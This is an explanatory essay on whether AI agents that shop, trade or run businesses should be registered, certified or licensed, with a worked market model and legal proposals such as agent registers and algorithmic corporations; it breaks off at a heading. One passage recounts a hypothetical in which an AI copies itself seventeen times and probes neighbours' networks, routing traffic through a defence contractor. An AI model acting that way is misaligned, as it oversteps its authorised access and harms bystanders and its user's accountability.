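# Registration, Certification or Licensing for AI Agents That Act in Markets

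## What the three gates are and why AI agents raise the question

Registration, certification and licensing are three conditions that a government or a trade can set on entering a market. Registration is a duty to appear on an official list. Certification is a mark of quality that sellers can earn by passing a test, but they can trade without it. Licensing prohibits trading without prior permission. All three developed around human workers and the firms that employ them. The question of extending them to AI agents is newer, because until recently hardly any software outside financial trading decided for itself what to buy or whom to deal with.

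An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on the world with tools, for example by paying a shop or signing a contract. It can book a flight, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the term for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. The difficulty for regulators starts with that limited involvement. Unlike a standing order at a bank, which does exactly what the customer set, an agent fills in the missing steps, and the vaguer the instruction, the more it fills in. Kolt and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, both use an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. Whoever gives that order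 cannot know which suppliers the agent will approach or what it will promise them.

### A shopper, an investor and a company manager

AI agents that shop for households are already a mass product. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's launch post, Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

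OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. It became available in September to subscribers who pay $100 a month and reached the $20 tier on December 2, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Each purchase through Meta's Muse needs separate approval, even if the shopper has saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's Wallet feature also completes purchases with the user's approval, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

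The investing agent moves savings and trades with them. In late September 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood offered one to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions in plain English. These can be as narrow as an order for $200 of Ford stock or as loose as a strategy that runs overnight and looks for opportunities. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described the safeguards: a separate account for the agent, limits on how much it can trade at a time, and a confirmation step that customers can switch on. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. The crypto exchange Coinbase and the German broker Scalable Capital have also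 opened their platforms to AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

The company manager is still an experiment and has so far lost money. In April 2026 the AI safety start-up Andon Labs put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Mona advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating and set up accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and within about a month it had spent over $16,000 against $5,700 in sales, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then Luna had lost track of a policy it had written itself, according to Stan in *An AI store manager just fired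 its first human worker* (2026).

A larger trial began on November 30, when Andon Labs let three leading models start five businesses each. Every business got $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and the rules allowed no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours, and that the model with the smallest average loss had sold nothing. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* include a venture called Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. Three days is too short to judge any business, so the losses are weak evidence about competence. The trial is better evidence that an agent can already take a stranger's money, and owe that stranger something, without a human checking each step.

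Each of these agents involves several parties. The developer builds the agent or its model, the deployer offers it as a service, the user is the person or firm on whose behalf it acts, and the counterparty is whoever the agent deals with. At Robinhood, the developer is OpenAI or Anthropic, the deployer is Robinhood, the user is the account holder, and the counterparty is whoever takes the other side of the trade. With Dots, OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

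### Registration, certification, licensing

Discussions usually start with the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which separates three levels of control over an occupation. Registration requires people who do a certain kind of work to put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to sign. One of Friedman's examples was the taxi trade, where a number in the cab lets a robbed passenger identify the driver. Certification means that an agency vouches for a person's skills, but people without the certificate may still do the same work. Licensing, which Friedman called licensure, restricts the work to people with permission from a recognised authority. Friedman distrusted each level more than the one before. He saw fair reasons for registration in some trades, thought private parties could supply most of the certification people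 wanted, and opposed licensing even for doctors.

Modern labour economists use nearly the same terms. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines a licence as legal authority to do a specific job, state certification as legal protection for a job title that people don't need in order to practise, and registration as a compulsory step that requires no qualifications. This definition of certification is narrower than Friedman's because it covers only titles that the law protects. Friedman's is more useful for AI agents because a private testing body could certify them as easily as a state could.

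Under a registration rule, Robinhood or its customer would enter the investing agent on a list, name someone responsible for it, and let it trade the same day. Under certification, a tester would examine the agent and award a mark if it passed. Agents without the mark could still trade, and customers could decide how much the mark mattered to them. Under licensing, the agent could not place an order until an authority had found that it met a minimum standard, the lowest quality at which a seller may enter the market.

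Carollo and colleagues compiled American occupational rules from 1870 to 2020 and found that licensing eventually replaced more than half of the certification and registration policies, while states seldom repealed a licensing policy. A government that starts by registering or certifying AI agents may therefore end up licensing them.

Licences also differ in who holds them. An occupational licence attaches to an individual worker and usually follows a formal test of competence, such as an exam. A business licence attaches to a firm or an establishment. A nurse keeps her licence when she moves to another hospital, and a restaurant keeps its licence when the cook leaves. An AI agent fits neither pattern well. It can sit a test, as a worker can, but one test might have to cover millions of copies, and the agent may change after the test. In November 2026 OpenAI began routing different Dots tasks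 to different underlying models to save computing power, as Forlini reported, so a dot can keep its name and its user while the underlying model changes from task to task. A business licence for the deployer would remain valid after such a change, but it would be poorer evidence of how well any particular agent shops or trades.

Hadfield and Koh nonetheless write that "a digital analog of occupational licensing may be necessary for market efficiency." They have in mind special training and fine-tuning for agents that work in fields such as law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure. Agents might also have to keep to approved platforms or protocols, where others could monitor them. Hadfield and Koh leave open how to do this, and ask whether public or private bodies should carry it out, how the rules should adapt as agents become more capable, and whether some agents are too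 dangerous to admit. Their chapter dates from September 2025, a year before Muse and Dots came out, and aimed to set questions for economists. It gives a reason to investigate licensing but is far from a design for it.

### What a gate might fix

The oldest argument for gates is that buyers cannot judge quality. Kolt expects agents to have information that their users lack, as doctors and boiler repairers do. If an investing agent does well for three months, its user cannot easily tell whether it is good or lucky. Once sellers pay Meta for sales that Muse brings them, shoppers cannot see whether the fee influenced a recommendation. According to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Muse gained ten million accounts in six weeks, which suggests that many people will try it anyway. But if users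 cannot tell good agents from bad and will pay only for average quality, developers of good agents have a reason to leave the market, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Third-party harm is damage to people who are neither buyer nor seller, and even a perfectly informed user may not care about it. Roberts suggested that trading agents might move into or out of an asset together and set off a panic. Hadfield and Koh give a reason to take this seriously. Copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out as those of many independent people might. Customers whose agents join the rush bear only part of the loss. The rest falls on investors who never used an agent, and customers' reviews of the service will not reflect it.

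Someone harmed by an AI agent may also have trouble finding a person or firm to hold liable. American law does not treat software as an agent in the legal sense. Kolt cites the Restatement of Agency, the standard summary of the common law on the subject, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". He argues that it is also unclear how a fine or social sanction could be applied to an AI agent, so in practice any penalty has to fall on a person or firm behind it. A counterparty may not know who that is. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that no comparable system of identity exists for AI agents. Even a known defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. If a company's whole capital is the $1,000 that Andon Labs gave each of its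 ventures, a customer who wins a $20,000 claim can collect at most $1,000, unless the law lets her collect from the people behind the company.

### The alternative of no gate

A government could also let agents in freely and deal with the damage afterwards, through liability, reviews and refunds. This is a serious option for the household shopper, who makes small purchases, approves each one, and can return an unwanted television. Reputation can also help a good deal. Hadfield and Koh note that before the modern regulatory state, merchants kept order through records and private clubs, because a trader who cheated one partner could lose the next. They add that this might fail with AI agents, which may be able to erase or falsify their records.

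The other two agents put more strain on this approach. A sleeping user cannot approve an overnight strategy's trades, and no shop will refund a bad trade. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal regimes hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or were powerless to avoid. Under the ordinary law of agency, a principal is liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. These rules do not clearly assign liability when an AI agent does something nobody expected. Robinhood says that hosting agents does not amount to giving financial advice, and that a customer who follows one is in much the same situation as someone who asked the internet or a friend. Roberts judged it unclear who would be liable if a trade went wrong. Courts may eventually settle that, but until they do, users can't count on compensation and deployers don't know how much care the law will require.

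### Three tests

Whether a gate would do better is partly an empirical question, and the long record of occupational and business licensing offers three ways to test it.

A gate improves quality if people get better service, and bystanders suffer less harm, with it than without it. This comparison has to include the buyers who go without the service once prices rise. Showing that the sellers who passed are better than those who failed is not enough.

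Capture is the use of a rule or a regulator to serve the regulated sellers instead of the public. It needs a separate test because support from incumbents, the sellers already in the market, is not evidence that a licence improves quality. In the model of Carollo and colleagues, licensing makes entry more expensive, which reduces the supply of workers, and it may also improve the average service, which raises demand. Either effect raises incumbents' pay. Incumbents therefore have reason to back both a licence that helps consumers and one that only keeps out rivals, so a legislator cannot tell from their support which kind is being proposed.

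Compliance cost is the money and time a seller spends to pass a gate and keep meeting its requirements. Much of it is likely to be the same for large and small sellers, so Meta could easily pay a sum that could stop a two-person start-up. For a company that starts with $1,000, as Andon Labs' ventures did, a $1,000 licence fee would double the capital it needs before its first sale.

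## What each gate does to a market: a worked example

A small invented market shows how the three gates work and where each one fails. Many developers each offer one investing agent, and the agents' quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller could earn q by putting its agent to another use, such as trading the seller's own money, while a buyer would get 1.5q from the same agent. One unit could be $100 a month. Each sale creates a surplus of 0.5q, so if every agent found a buyer, the surplus would average 0.25 per agent, the most this market can produce. Buyers know the range of quality but can't see where any particular agent falls in it. There are more buyers than agents, so buyers bid the price up to what they expect an agent to be worth.

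### No gate

At a price of 0.80, sellers whose agents are better than 0.80 leave because they can earn more elsewhere. The remaining agents have an average quality of 0.40, which a buyer values at 0.60. At a price of 0.60, more sellers with better agents leave, the average drops to 0.30, and buyers will pay only 0.45. At any price p, the average quality is p/2 and buyers offer 0.75p, so the price keeps falling until nobody trades. The surplus is zero, even though every sale could have made both sides better off.

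Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked through the same problem for used cars, with quality from 0 to 2 and the same factor of 1.5. He also listed institutions that counteract it, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and licensing. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that AI agents that hire other agents already face this problem. The common protocols for connecting agents let an agent advertise a skill but have no field for how often it gets the job right, so a reliable agent and an overconfident one publish the same advertisement. Mittal's argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no measurements of an actual agent market.

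The collapse depends on how much buyers value an agent. If they valued it at 2q, they would pay 1.00 for an agent of average quality, every seller would accept, and the market would work without a gate. Hidden quality alone is therefore a weak argument for regulation.

### A licence, and who sets the standard

Suppose an authority bans agents with quality below 1/3. At a price of 1.00, all remaining sellers are willing to sell. Their average quality is 2/3, which buyers value at 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.00, so the price holds. The market loses only the surplus from the banned agents, leaving 0.25 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.222.

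The same steps work for any minimum standard L. If L is below 1/3, only sellers whose quality is between L and the price p take part. Buyers then pay 0.75(L + p), so the price settles at 3L. If L is 1/3 or higher, every seller who meets the standard sells, and the price is 0.75(1 + L).

| Minimum standard | Price | Agents that trade | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.080 |
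| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1/3 to 1 | 0.222 |
| 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.188 |
| 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.090 |

A standard of 0.20 is too weak to bring back the best sellers. With a standard above 1/3, the best sellers are already in the market, so making it stricter only removes agents that buyers would have been glad to have.

Suppose the authority lets a board of sellers set the standard, and the members' agents all have quality above 0.80. Each member earns the price minus q, and the price rises with the standard, so the members choose 0.80, the highest standard that all of them can pass. The price rises from 1.00 to 1.35, and the members' combined profit rises from 0.02 to 0.09. Sellers whose agents have quality between 1/3 and 0.80 are excluded and lose 0.202, and the surplus falls from 0.222 to 0.09.

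This is a small version of the economist Hayne Leland's argument in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). Leland showed that a minimum standard can raise welfare when buyers cannot see quality, and that a profession that writes its own standard will probably set it too high. Part of the benefit comes from higher prices, which attract able people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. According to Svorny's 1997 review, *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, Leland meant his argument as a counterexample to the view that licensing can never help, and he preferred certification.

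The standard depends on who sits on the board. A board that maximised the total profit of all sellers would choose 1/3, because sellers collect the whole surplus in this example. If licensed sellers decided by majority vote, they would raise the standard to about 2/3, because half of them have agents better than that. A second vote among the remaining sellers would raise it to about 5/6. Finding out who sits on real boards requires evidence on standard-setting.

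Buyers only break even in every row of the table because the example assumes that they can enter freely, as does *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025). In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2019) model professions in which skill is scarce and find that a standard leaves buyers worse off. Before regulation, the price already reflects the risk of hiring a charlatan. A standard lowers that risk, and the price rises to match. The standard also leaves fewer sellers to compete, which raises the price further. Public information about who the charlatans are has the same effect in their model, so the objection applies to certificates as well.

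Their result needs a fixed supply of skill, whereas Leland assumed that higher prices would bring in more good sellers. Software looks closer to Leland's case, since a developer can copy a good agent. But Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, note that the cost of computing limits how many copies can work at once. If computing power were scarce, Berk and van Binsbergen's objection would partly apply again.

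### A certificate

An accurate mark for agents with quality above 1/3 produces the same surplus as the licence without banning anyone. Marked agents sell for 1.00. Unmarked agents can still trade, but buyers know their quality lies between 0 and 1/3. The unmarked market collapses as the whole market did before.

A second, lower mark can recover most of this loss. Agents between 1/9 and 1/3 have an average quality of 2/9, so buyers will pay 1/3 for them and every seller in the group will accept. This adds 0.025 to the surplus, bringing it to about 0.247. The licensing authority could not match that with a single standard, because any standard low enough to admit these agents would drive out the best ones.

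A third mark, at 1/27, would add less than 0.003. *Labels* (2026) proves more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, fine grades at the bottom of the scale cost more than they are worth, and the lowest types are better left together under a free default label.

### A register

A register does not test agents, so it can help only through what happens after a sale. Suppose it lets every buyer find the seller, and the law requires the seller to refund any shortfall. A seller promises top quality and charges 1.50. The agent has a quality of 0.40, so the buyer receives 0.60 of value and a refund of 0.90. The seller keeps 0.60, which is still more than the 0.40 it could have earned elsewhere. Every seller likewise keeps 1.5q, so everyone trades and the surplus reaches the full 0.25. If sellers are judgment-proof, buyers cannot collect refunds and the surplus is zero, as it was without a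 gate.

Refunds don't have to be complete. If buyers recover one third of every shortfall, the price is 1.00 and a seller of quality q refunds 0.5(1 − q). The seller keeps at least q, so all sellers still trade. If buyers recover less than one third, the market collapses. At one third, no seller has to refund more than 0.50, so holding back half the price until the buyer has seen the results would cover any refund.

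This result is attractive, but it probably would not hold in an open software market, because the seller of a worthless agent still keeps 0.50. That does little harm while the number of sellers is fixed. But a worthless agent costs almost nothing to put on sale, and enough of them would lower average quality until buyers left. Full refunds remove the incentive to sell worthless agents, but they require the buyer to prove the whole shortfall. For an investing agent, the buyer would have to show that the shortfall came from the agent rather than from a bad quarter in the market.

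### When a ban beats a certificate

If buyers ignored marks, a certificate would achieve nothing. A licence would still produce 0.222, because it would keep agents below the standard off the market. Inattention is therefore one of the better arguments for a ban, but the experimental evidence supports it only in part. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, which they could do themselves or pass to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy score, which was only part of its quality, helped people avoid the poor systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in their number.

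People used the labels but didn't trust good systems enough. When they had full information and poor systems were most common, participants delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have with full delegation. Banning the poor systems might not have fixed this, since participants were already avoiding them.

In *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed*, Buehler and Schuett (2014) model two firms that choose how much to spend on quality, which only some consumers can see. A minimum standard makes the two products more alike, so the firms compete harder on price, and one may decide not to enter the market. A certificate leaves the firms free to differ, and it does better than the standard when few consumers can see quality for themselves.

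Harm to third parties is a stronger reason for a ban. Under the two-mark certificate, the agents between 1/9 and 1/3 create an average surplus of 0.111 each. If each also does 0.15 of damage to outsiders, say by worsening a sell-off, the market would be better without them. A better label would not prevent the damage. A register could solve the problem if injured outsiders could trace the seller and collect compensation, because sellers would then leave whenever the damage exceeded the surplus. If the sellers cannot pay, a ban is the remaining option.

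Two things weaken this case. First, Svorny points out that if electricians are expensive, people may do their own wiring, which could cause more fires. The equivalent here would be a user who downloads a free model and lets it trade unsupervised. Second, a quality standard screens out bad agents, but the harm may come from good ones, since copies of an excellent trading agent can still all sell at the same moment.

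Svorny also discusses the paternalistic argument that some people choose badly and the state should choose for them. But if those people are poor, higher prices may push them into a black market where they do even worse.

Svorny argues for licensing as a means of punishment, because a seller can avoid a fine by moving its assets or going bankrupt but cannot avoid losing its licence. In the example, a licensed seller of quality 0.50 earns 1.00 and would lose half of that if the authority expelled it. Svorny argues that certification can't provide the same threat, because uncertified rivals would compete those profits away. Whether they would depends on the market. In this example unmarked agents find no buyers, so a seller would lose as much by losing an accurate mark as by losing a licence. Neither threat works if the seller can return the next day under a new name, so licensing software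 requires a reliable register.

### Bad tests and expensive ones

Suppose the test fails one in ten agents that meet the standard and passes one in ten that don't. Some poor agents now hold licences, so buyers will no longer pay 1.00. The best sellers leave, average quality falls again, and the price settles at about 0.83. The surplus drops from 0.222 to 0.132. The authority can bring it back up to 0.191 by raising the standard to 0.41. But a self-interested board would ask for the same change and could give the same reason.

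A certificate with one mark does just as badly on these numbers. But a good agent that wrongly fails can still offer a guarantee or a free trial, which a ban would rule out. If tests are poor, refunds backed by a register look better than either, because they depend on what the agent did for the buyer.

Errors of this size are plausible. Zhang and colleagues describe benchmark scores as a form of certification for AI agents that is often only weakly linked to performance on real work. Software can also retake a test cheaply. If a poor agent has a one-in-ten chance of passing by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one pass. A tester would have to limit attempts or count all of them.

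Sellers may not mind an unreliable test. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) found that sellers in two-seller laboratory markets earned higher profits when certificates were noisy than when they were accurate. When accurate certificates show that two products are equally good, their sellers have to compete on price. When a random error makes one product look better, its seller can charge more.

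If passing the test costs each seller 0.05, a licence with a standard of 1/3 no longer keeps the best sellers in the market. The price falls to 0.85 and the surplus to 0.109. Raising the standard to 0.40 restores the surplus to 0.18. High testing costs favour certification and registration over licensing, because certification lets sellers who would gain little skip the test, and registration should cost less than any test. The actual costs would have to be measured.

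Voluntary certificates can still waste money. In the earlier case where buyers value agents at 2q, the market works without help. If a mark for the better half costs 0.10 to earn, marked agents sell for 1.50 and unmarked ones for 0.50, so every seller who can get the mark buys it. The same agents trade as before, but the total falls by the 0.05 spent on tests. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim describe a related loss. When good sellers earn a mark, the average quality of the unmarked group falls, which can push out the good sellers still in it.

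### Investment when the seller is software

So far quality has been fixed, and a good seller's only choice has been to stay or leave. That fits a talented person who can pick another career better than it fits software, because a developer can sell an agent to the public and still use it for other work. Suppose instead that the agents have no better use elsewhere and each costs 0.40 in computing to run. Without a gate, buyers pay 0.75, every seller stays and the surplus is 0.35. An accurate gate that removed the agents not worth their running costs, those with quality below about 0.27, would raise the surplus to 0.403. The gain is 0.053, compared with a gain of 0.222 in the original market.

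In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that Leland's conclusions depend on this assumption. If better sellers have less to gain elsewhere, licensing is no longer always desirable. An investing agent may be an exception among software, because a working trading strategy is often worth more to an owner who keeps it private.

Hidden quality can also cause harm earlier, when developers decide how much to spend on reliability. Mittal argues that a developer who pays for computing, careful design and evaluation earns no more than one who merely claims reliability, and so has reason to stop paying.

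The economist Carl Shapiro (1986) analysed this kind of problem for human professionals in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*. In his model, licensing forces professionals to invest in training, which makes careful work easier. Suppose a careful job is worth 1.00 to the customer and a careless one 0.50. Care costs an untrained worker 0.40 and a trained one 0.10, training costs 0.20 per job, and a good reputation is worth 0.25 in future business. An untrained worker cuts corners, because care costs 0.40 and the reputation is worth only 0.25. A trained worker takes care and gains 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.20 cost of training. If customers can't see who has trained, nobody trains and each job produces a net value of 0.50. Compulsory training raises that to 1.00 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70.

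If customers can see a professional's training, they will pay extra for it, so training need not be compulsory. Shapiro found that licensing then leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. When licensing does raise total welfare, it tends to help customers who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who would have chosen something cheaper. Under certification, professionals in the model may train too much in order to stand out.

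For an AI agent, the developer's spending on fine-tuning and testing before release is most like a professional's training. Shapiro's argument could apply to agents if, for example, a model tuned for tax work needed less computing to check each answer. But the model behind an agent can change, whereas a surgeon keeps their training, so a licence would have to require the investment again for each new version.

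Some of this investment is also easier to observe than a doctor's skill. Mittal proposes that agents publish test results that outsiders can reproduce, with the version number and an expiry date. Where that works, Shapiro's result counts against a licence, and a certificate should be enough. Effort on each job is harder to observe. Zhang and colleagues treat computing power as an agent's effort, and a provider could save money by using less of it for a customer who won't notice. They also point out that an agent paid by the amount of text it processes has an incentive to produce too much. An entry test would not remove either incentive, but liability for the result could if the customer can detect poor work and the provider can pay.

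## Registration: tying an agent to someone who answers for it

In the worked example, a register repaired the market only if a buyer with a bad agent could find the seller and collect a refund. A register therefore has to identify the seller, and there has to be money to pay the refund. Most proposals for registering AI agents concentrate on identification, which is difficult because software can copy itself, change its underlying model or disappear after a minute's work.

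### One order in five steps

Suppose a florist's AI agent orders $600 of tulips from a wholesaler it has never dealt with. Before the order, a registrar gave the agent an identifier, probably a string of letters and digits, because trade names are easy to confuse. The registrar also recorded that the florist answers for the agent, with an address where a court can deliver legal papers. Company registers already do this for companies. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that someone suing a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because the public record lists where to send the claim.

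The agent then shows its identifier with the order. The identifier alone proves little, since any program that has seen it can copy it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the agent sign the order with a private key, a number that only its holder knows. The register publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature without learning the private key. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way, billions of times a day.

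Next, the wholesaler's software looks up the entry and checks that the signature is genuine, the registration is still valid and the order is within the agent's authority. Arbel and colleagues suggest the register could store limits for each key, such as a maximum of $10,000, one type of asset or an expiry date. An order over the limit would fail, as a card payment over the card's limit does. Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds.

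If the florist's agent turns out to be cheating its suppliers, the registrar suspends the entry, and the next wholesaler's check fails.

All this only makes it possible to find the florist and stop the agent from trading, and even that can fail if the florist registered under a false name, a thief copied the key, or the wholesaler doesn't check. AI Frontiers describes the protocols and standards for this work as early-stage, and the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents as still missing.

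### Why the wholesaler would look

Hadfield's main contribution concerns businesses, such as wholesalers, that deal with an agent without checking its registration. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register for the most advanced AI models, with duties for the businesses that buy them as well as for developers. A business that bought a model's services without verifying its registration would face a penalty. Employers face similar penalties if they hire someone without checking that the person may work in the country, as do banks that open an account for a company that doesn't exist. Hadfield now applies the same idea to agents.

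This makes a register much easier to enforce. The state does not have to search for unregistered agents, because the businesses they approach turn them away. A foreign developer may be out of reach of the courts, but it still has a reason to register because it needs customers. Registration also becomes what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Once the registrar revokes an entry, law-abiding businesses must refuse the agent, so it quickly loses its economic value even if nobody can find the computer it runs on.

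Hadfield's article is an argument about legal design and reports no trial of the idea. How well the switch works would depend on how many businesses check. Suppose the wholesaler earns $60 on the tulips, and inspectors discover one unchecked sale in a hundred. The fine would have to exceed $6,000 for the wholesaler to be better off turning away an unregistered agent. A suspended agent can also approach thousands of sellers at almost no cost, and it needs to find only a few careless ones. Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and suggest making a counterparty that fails to check jointly liable for the harm.

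The duty would also need to fall on firms that can carry it out. Hadfield's model register puts it on commercial buyers. But a shopper dealing with a fraudulent selling agent can hardly inspect cryptographic signatures, so the marketplace or the payment company would have to check them.

Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, consider the hardest case, an agent that nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution. One can arise by accident, for instance if its creator dies while it is running. The law cannot order such an agent to register, but the agent still has to buy computing power and move money. Cowen and Pearson would hold firms liable if they sell it those services. They compare an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag. No law forces the ship to choose a flag, but it has trouble finding a port without one.

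They concede that some agents will evade the rule with private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency. The rule will mostly catch law-abiding agents. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, replies that this is true of most regulation. People use fake identities to get past banks' customer checks, and nobody thinks the checks should be abolished for that reason. This seems right for fraud and unpaid bills, where catching most offenders does a lot of good. It is less reassuring if the few agents that evade the rule cause the worst harm.

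Broughel also warns about the power such a system gives a government. From 2013 to 2017, the US Justice Department ran Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. He objects to the choice of targets and the lack of any statute behind the programme, but he accepts the use of intermediaries when the law openly names conduct that no one defends. A registrar who could silence any commercial agent within a second would need limits at least that strict.

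A mistaken suspension could also be expensive. If an investing agent loses its registration while it holds a falling share, it cannot sell, and its user may be asleep. The registrar would need to let the owner take over open positions and to hear appeals quickly. But if the fault is in a shared model, suspending one agent leaves thousands of others with the same fault. To suspend them all, the registrar would have to record which model is behind each agent and keep that record current, which would be hard for a service like Dots that sends different tasks to different models.

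Hadfield leaves open who should pay when an agent does harm. A legislature could make the user or the developer strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), and the register would then have to name that person or firm. Hadfield also thinks there is a reasonable chance agents will eventually need to own property and face lawsuits themselves, as companies do. Private registers could handle disputes between their own members, but an injured outsider would need a public one. When Hadfield wrote, no American register dealt specifically with AI. New York has since opened one under its RAISE Act, but it lists large developers rather than individual agents.

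### Seventeen copies and one signature

A register is little use if nobody can tell which registered agent acted. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A user accepts Claude's offer to speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the user's door because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy of Claude that approved the route.

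The authors distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. Thick identity groups together the software that pursues the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. The authors want thick identity because an agent's owner often could not have foreseen or prevented the harm. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee, who was in the best position to prevent it. A legal system that could punish only Walmart would deter far fewer murders.

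They propose to solve both problems with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. Its human owners must disclose who they are. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A managing agent holds the master key and issues tokens, which are limited permissions, to other agents. In the story, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the network settings without changing them, and another a token to spend up to $100. A supplier checks the token and doesn't need to know whether the two copies count as the same agent.

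Legally, anything an agent does with the A-corp's key or tokens is the A-corp's own act. The company cannot defend itself by blaming a rogue copy, because copies have no separate legal status. A court therefore has to establish whose key signed the action, which it can do, rather than which AI took it. The supplier need not learn the owner's name from the credential. As with a credit card, the name could stay private until an investigator had legal grounds to ask for it.

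This suits purchases and contracts, which need a signature to take effect, better than it suits the intrusion in the story. A program that enters a neighbour's network with a default password presents no credential, and the network doesn't require one. Investigators might still get a lead from signatures on the services that the agents bought along the way. The authors see a related gap for people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle. Partly for this reason, they think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps. A narrower requirement would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

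Their solution to thick identity is more speculative. Whatever an agent's goal, it needs money and computing power to achieve it. They infer that a managing agent will guard the company's assets and share the master key only with software that has the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their assets and fail, and the survivors will behave like single agents that respond to fines. No A-corp exists yet, so this prediction is untested. It also assumes that the managing agent is competent with its assets. The café agent's order of 3,000 rubber gloves is a reason to doubt that, at least for now.

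The other weak point is that an A-corp may not have enough money to pay what it owes. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what they had put into the company. This is meant to attract owners, and courts could still reach their personal assets if the company had too little capital for its business or served as cover for fraud. But limited liability brings back the problem of the venture that has $1,000 and owes a customer $20,000. They say they could accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. They also expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage owners from creating a new one for every task, though that cost would also deter some honest newcomers.

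Argentina may test a more limited version first. On May 29, 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp, welcomes the liability rule but objects that the bill provides no keys, no register of them and no disclosure of owners, so a victim might never learn which company to sue.

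### Legal protection in exchange for a bond

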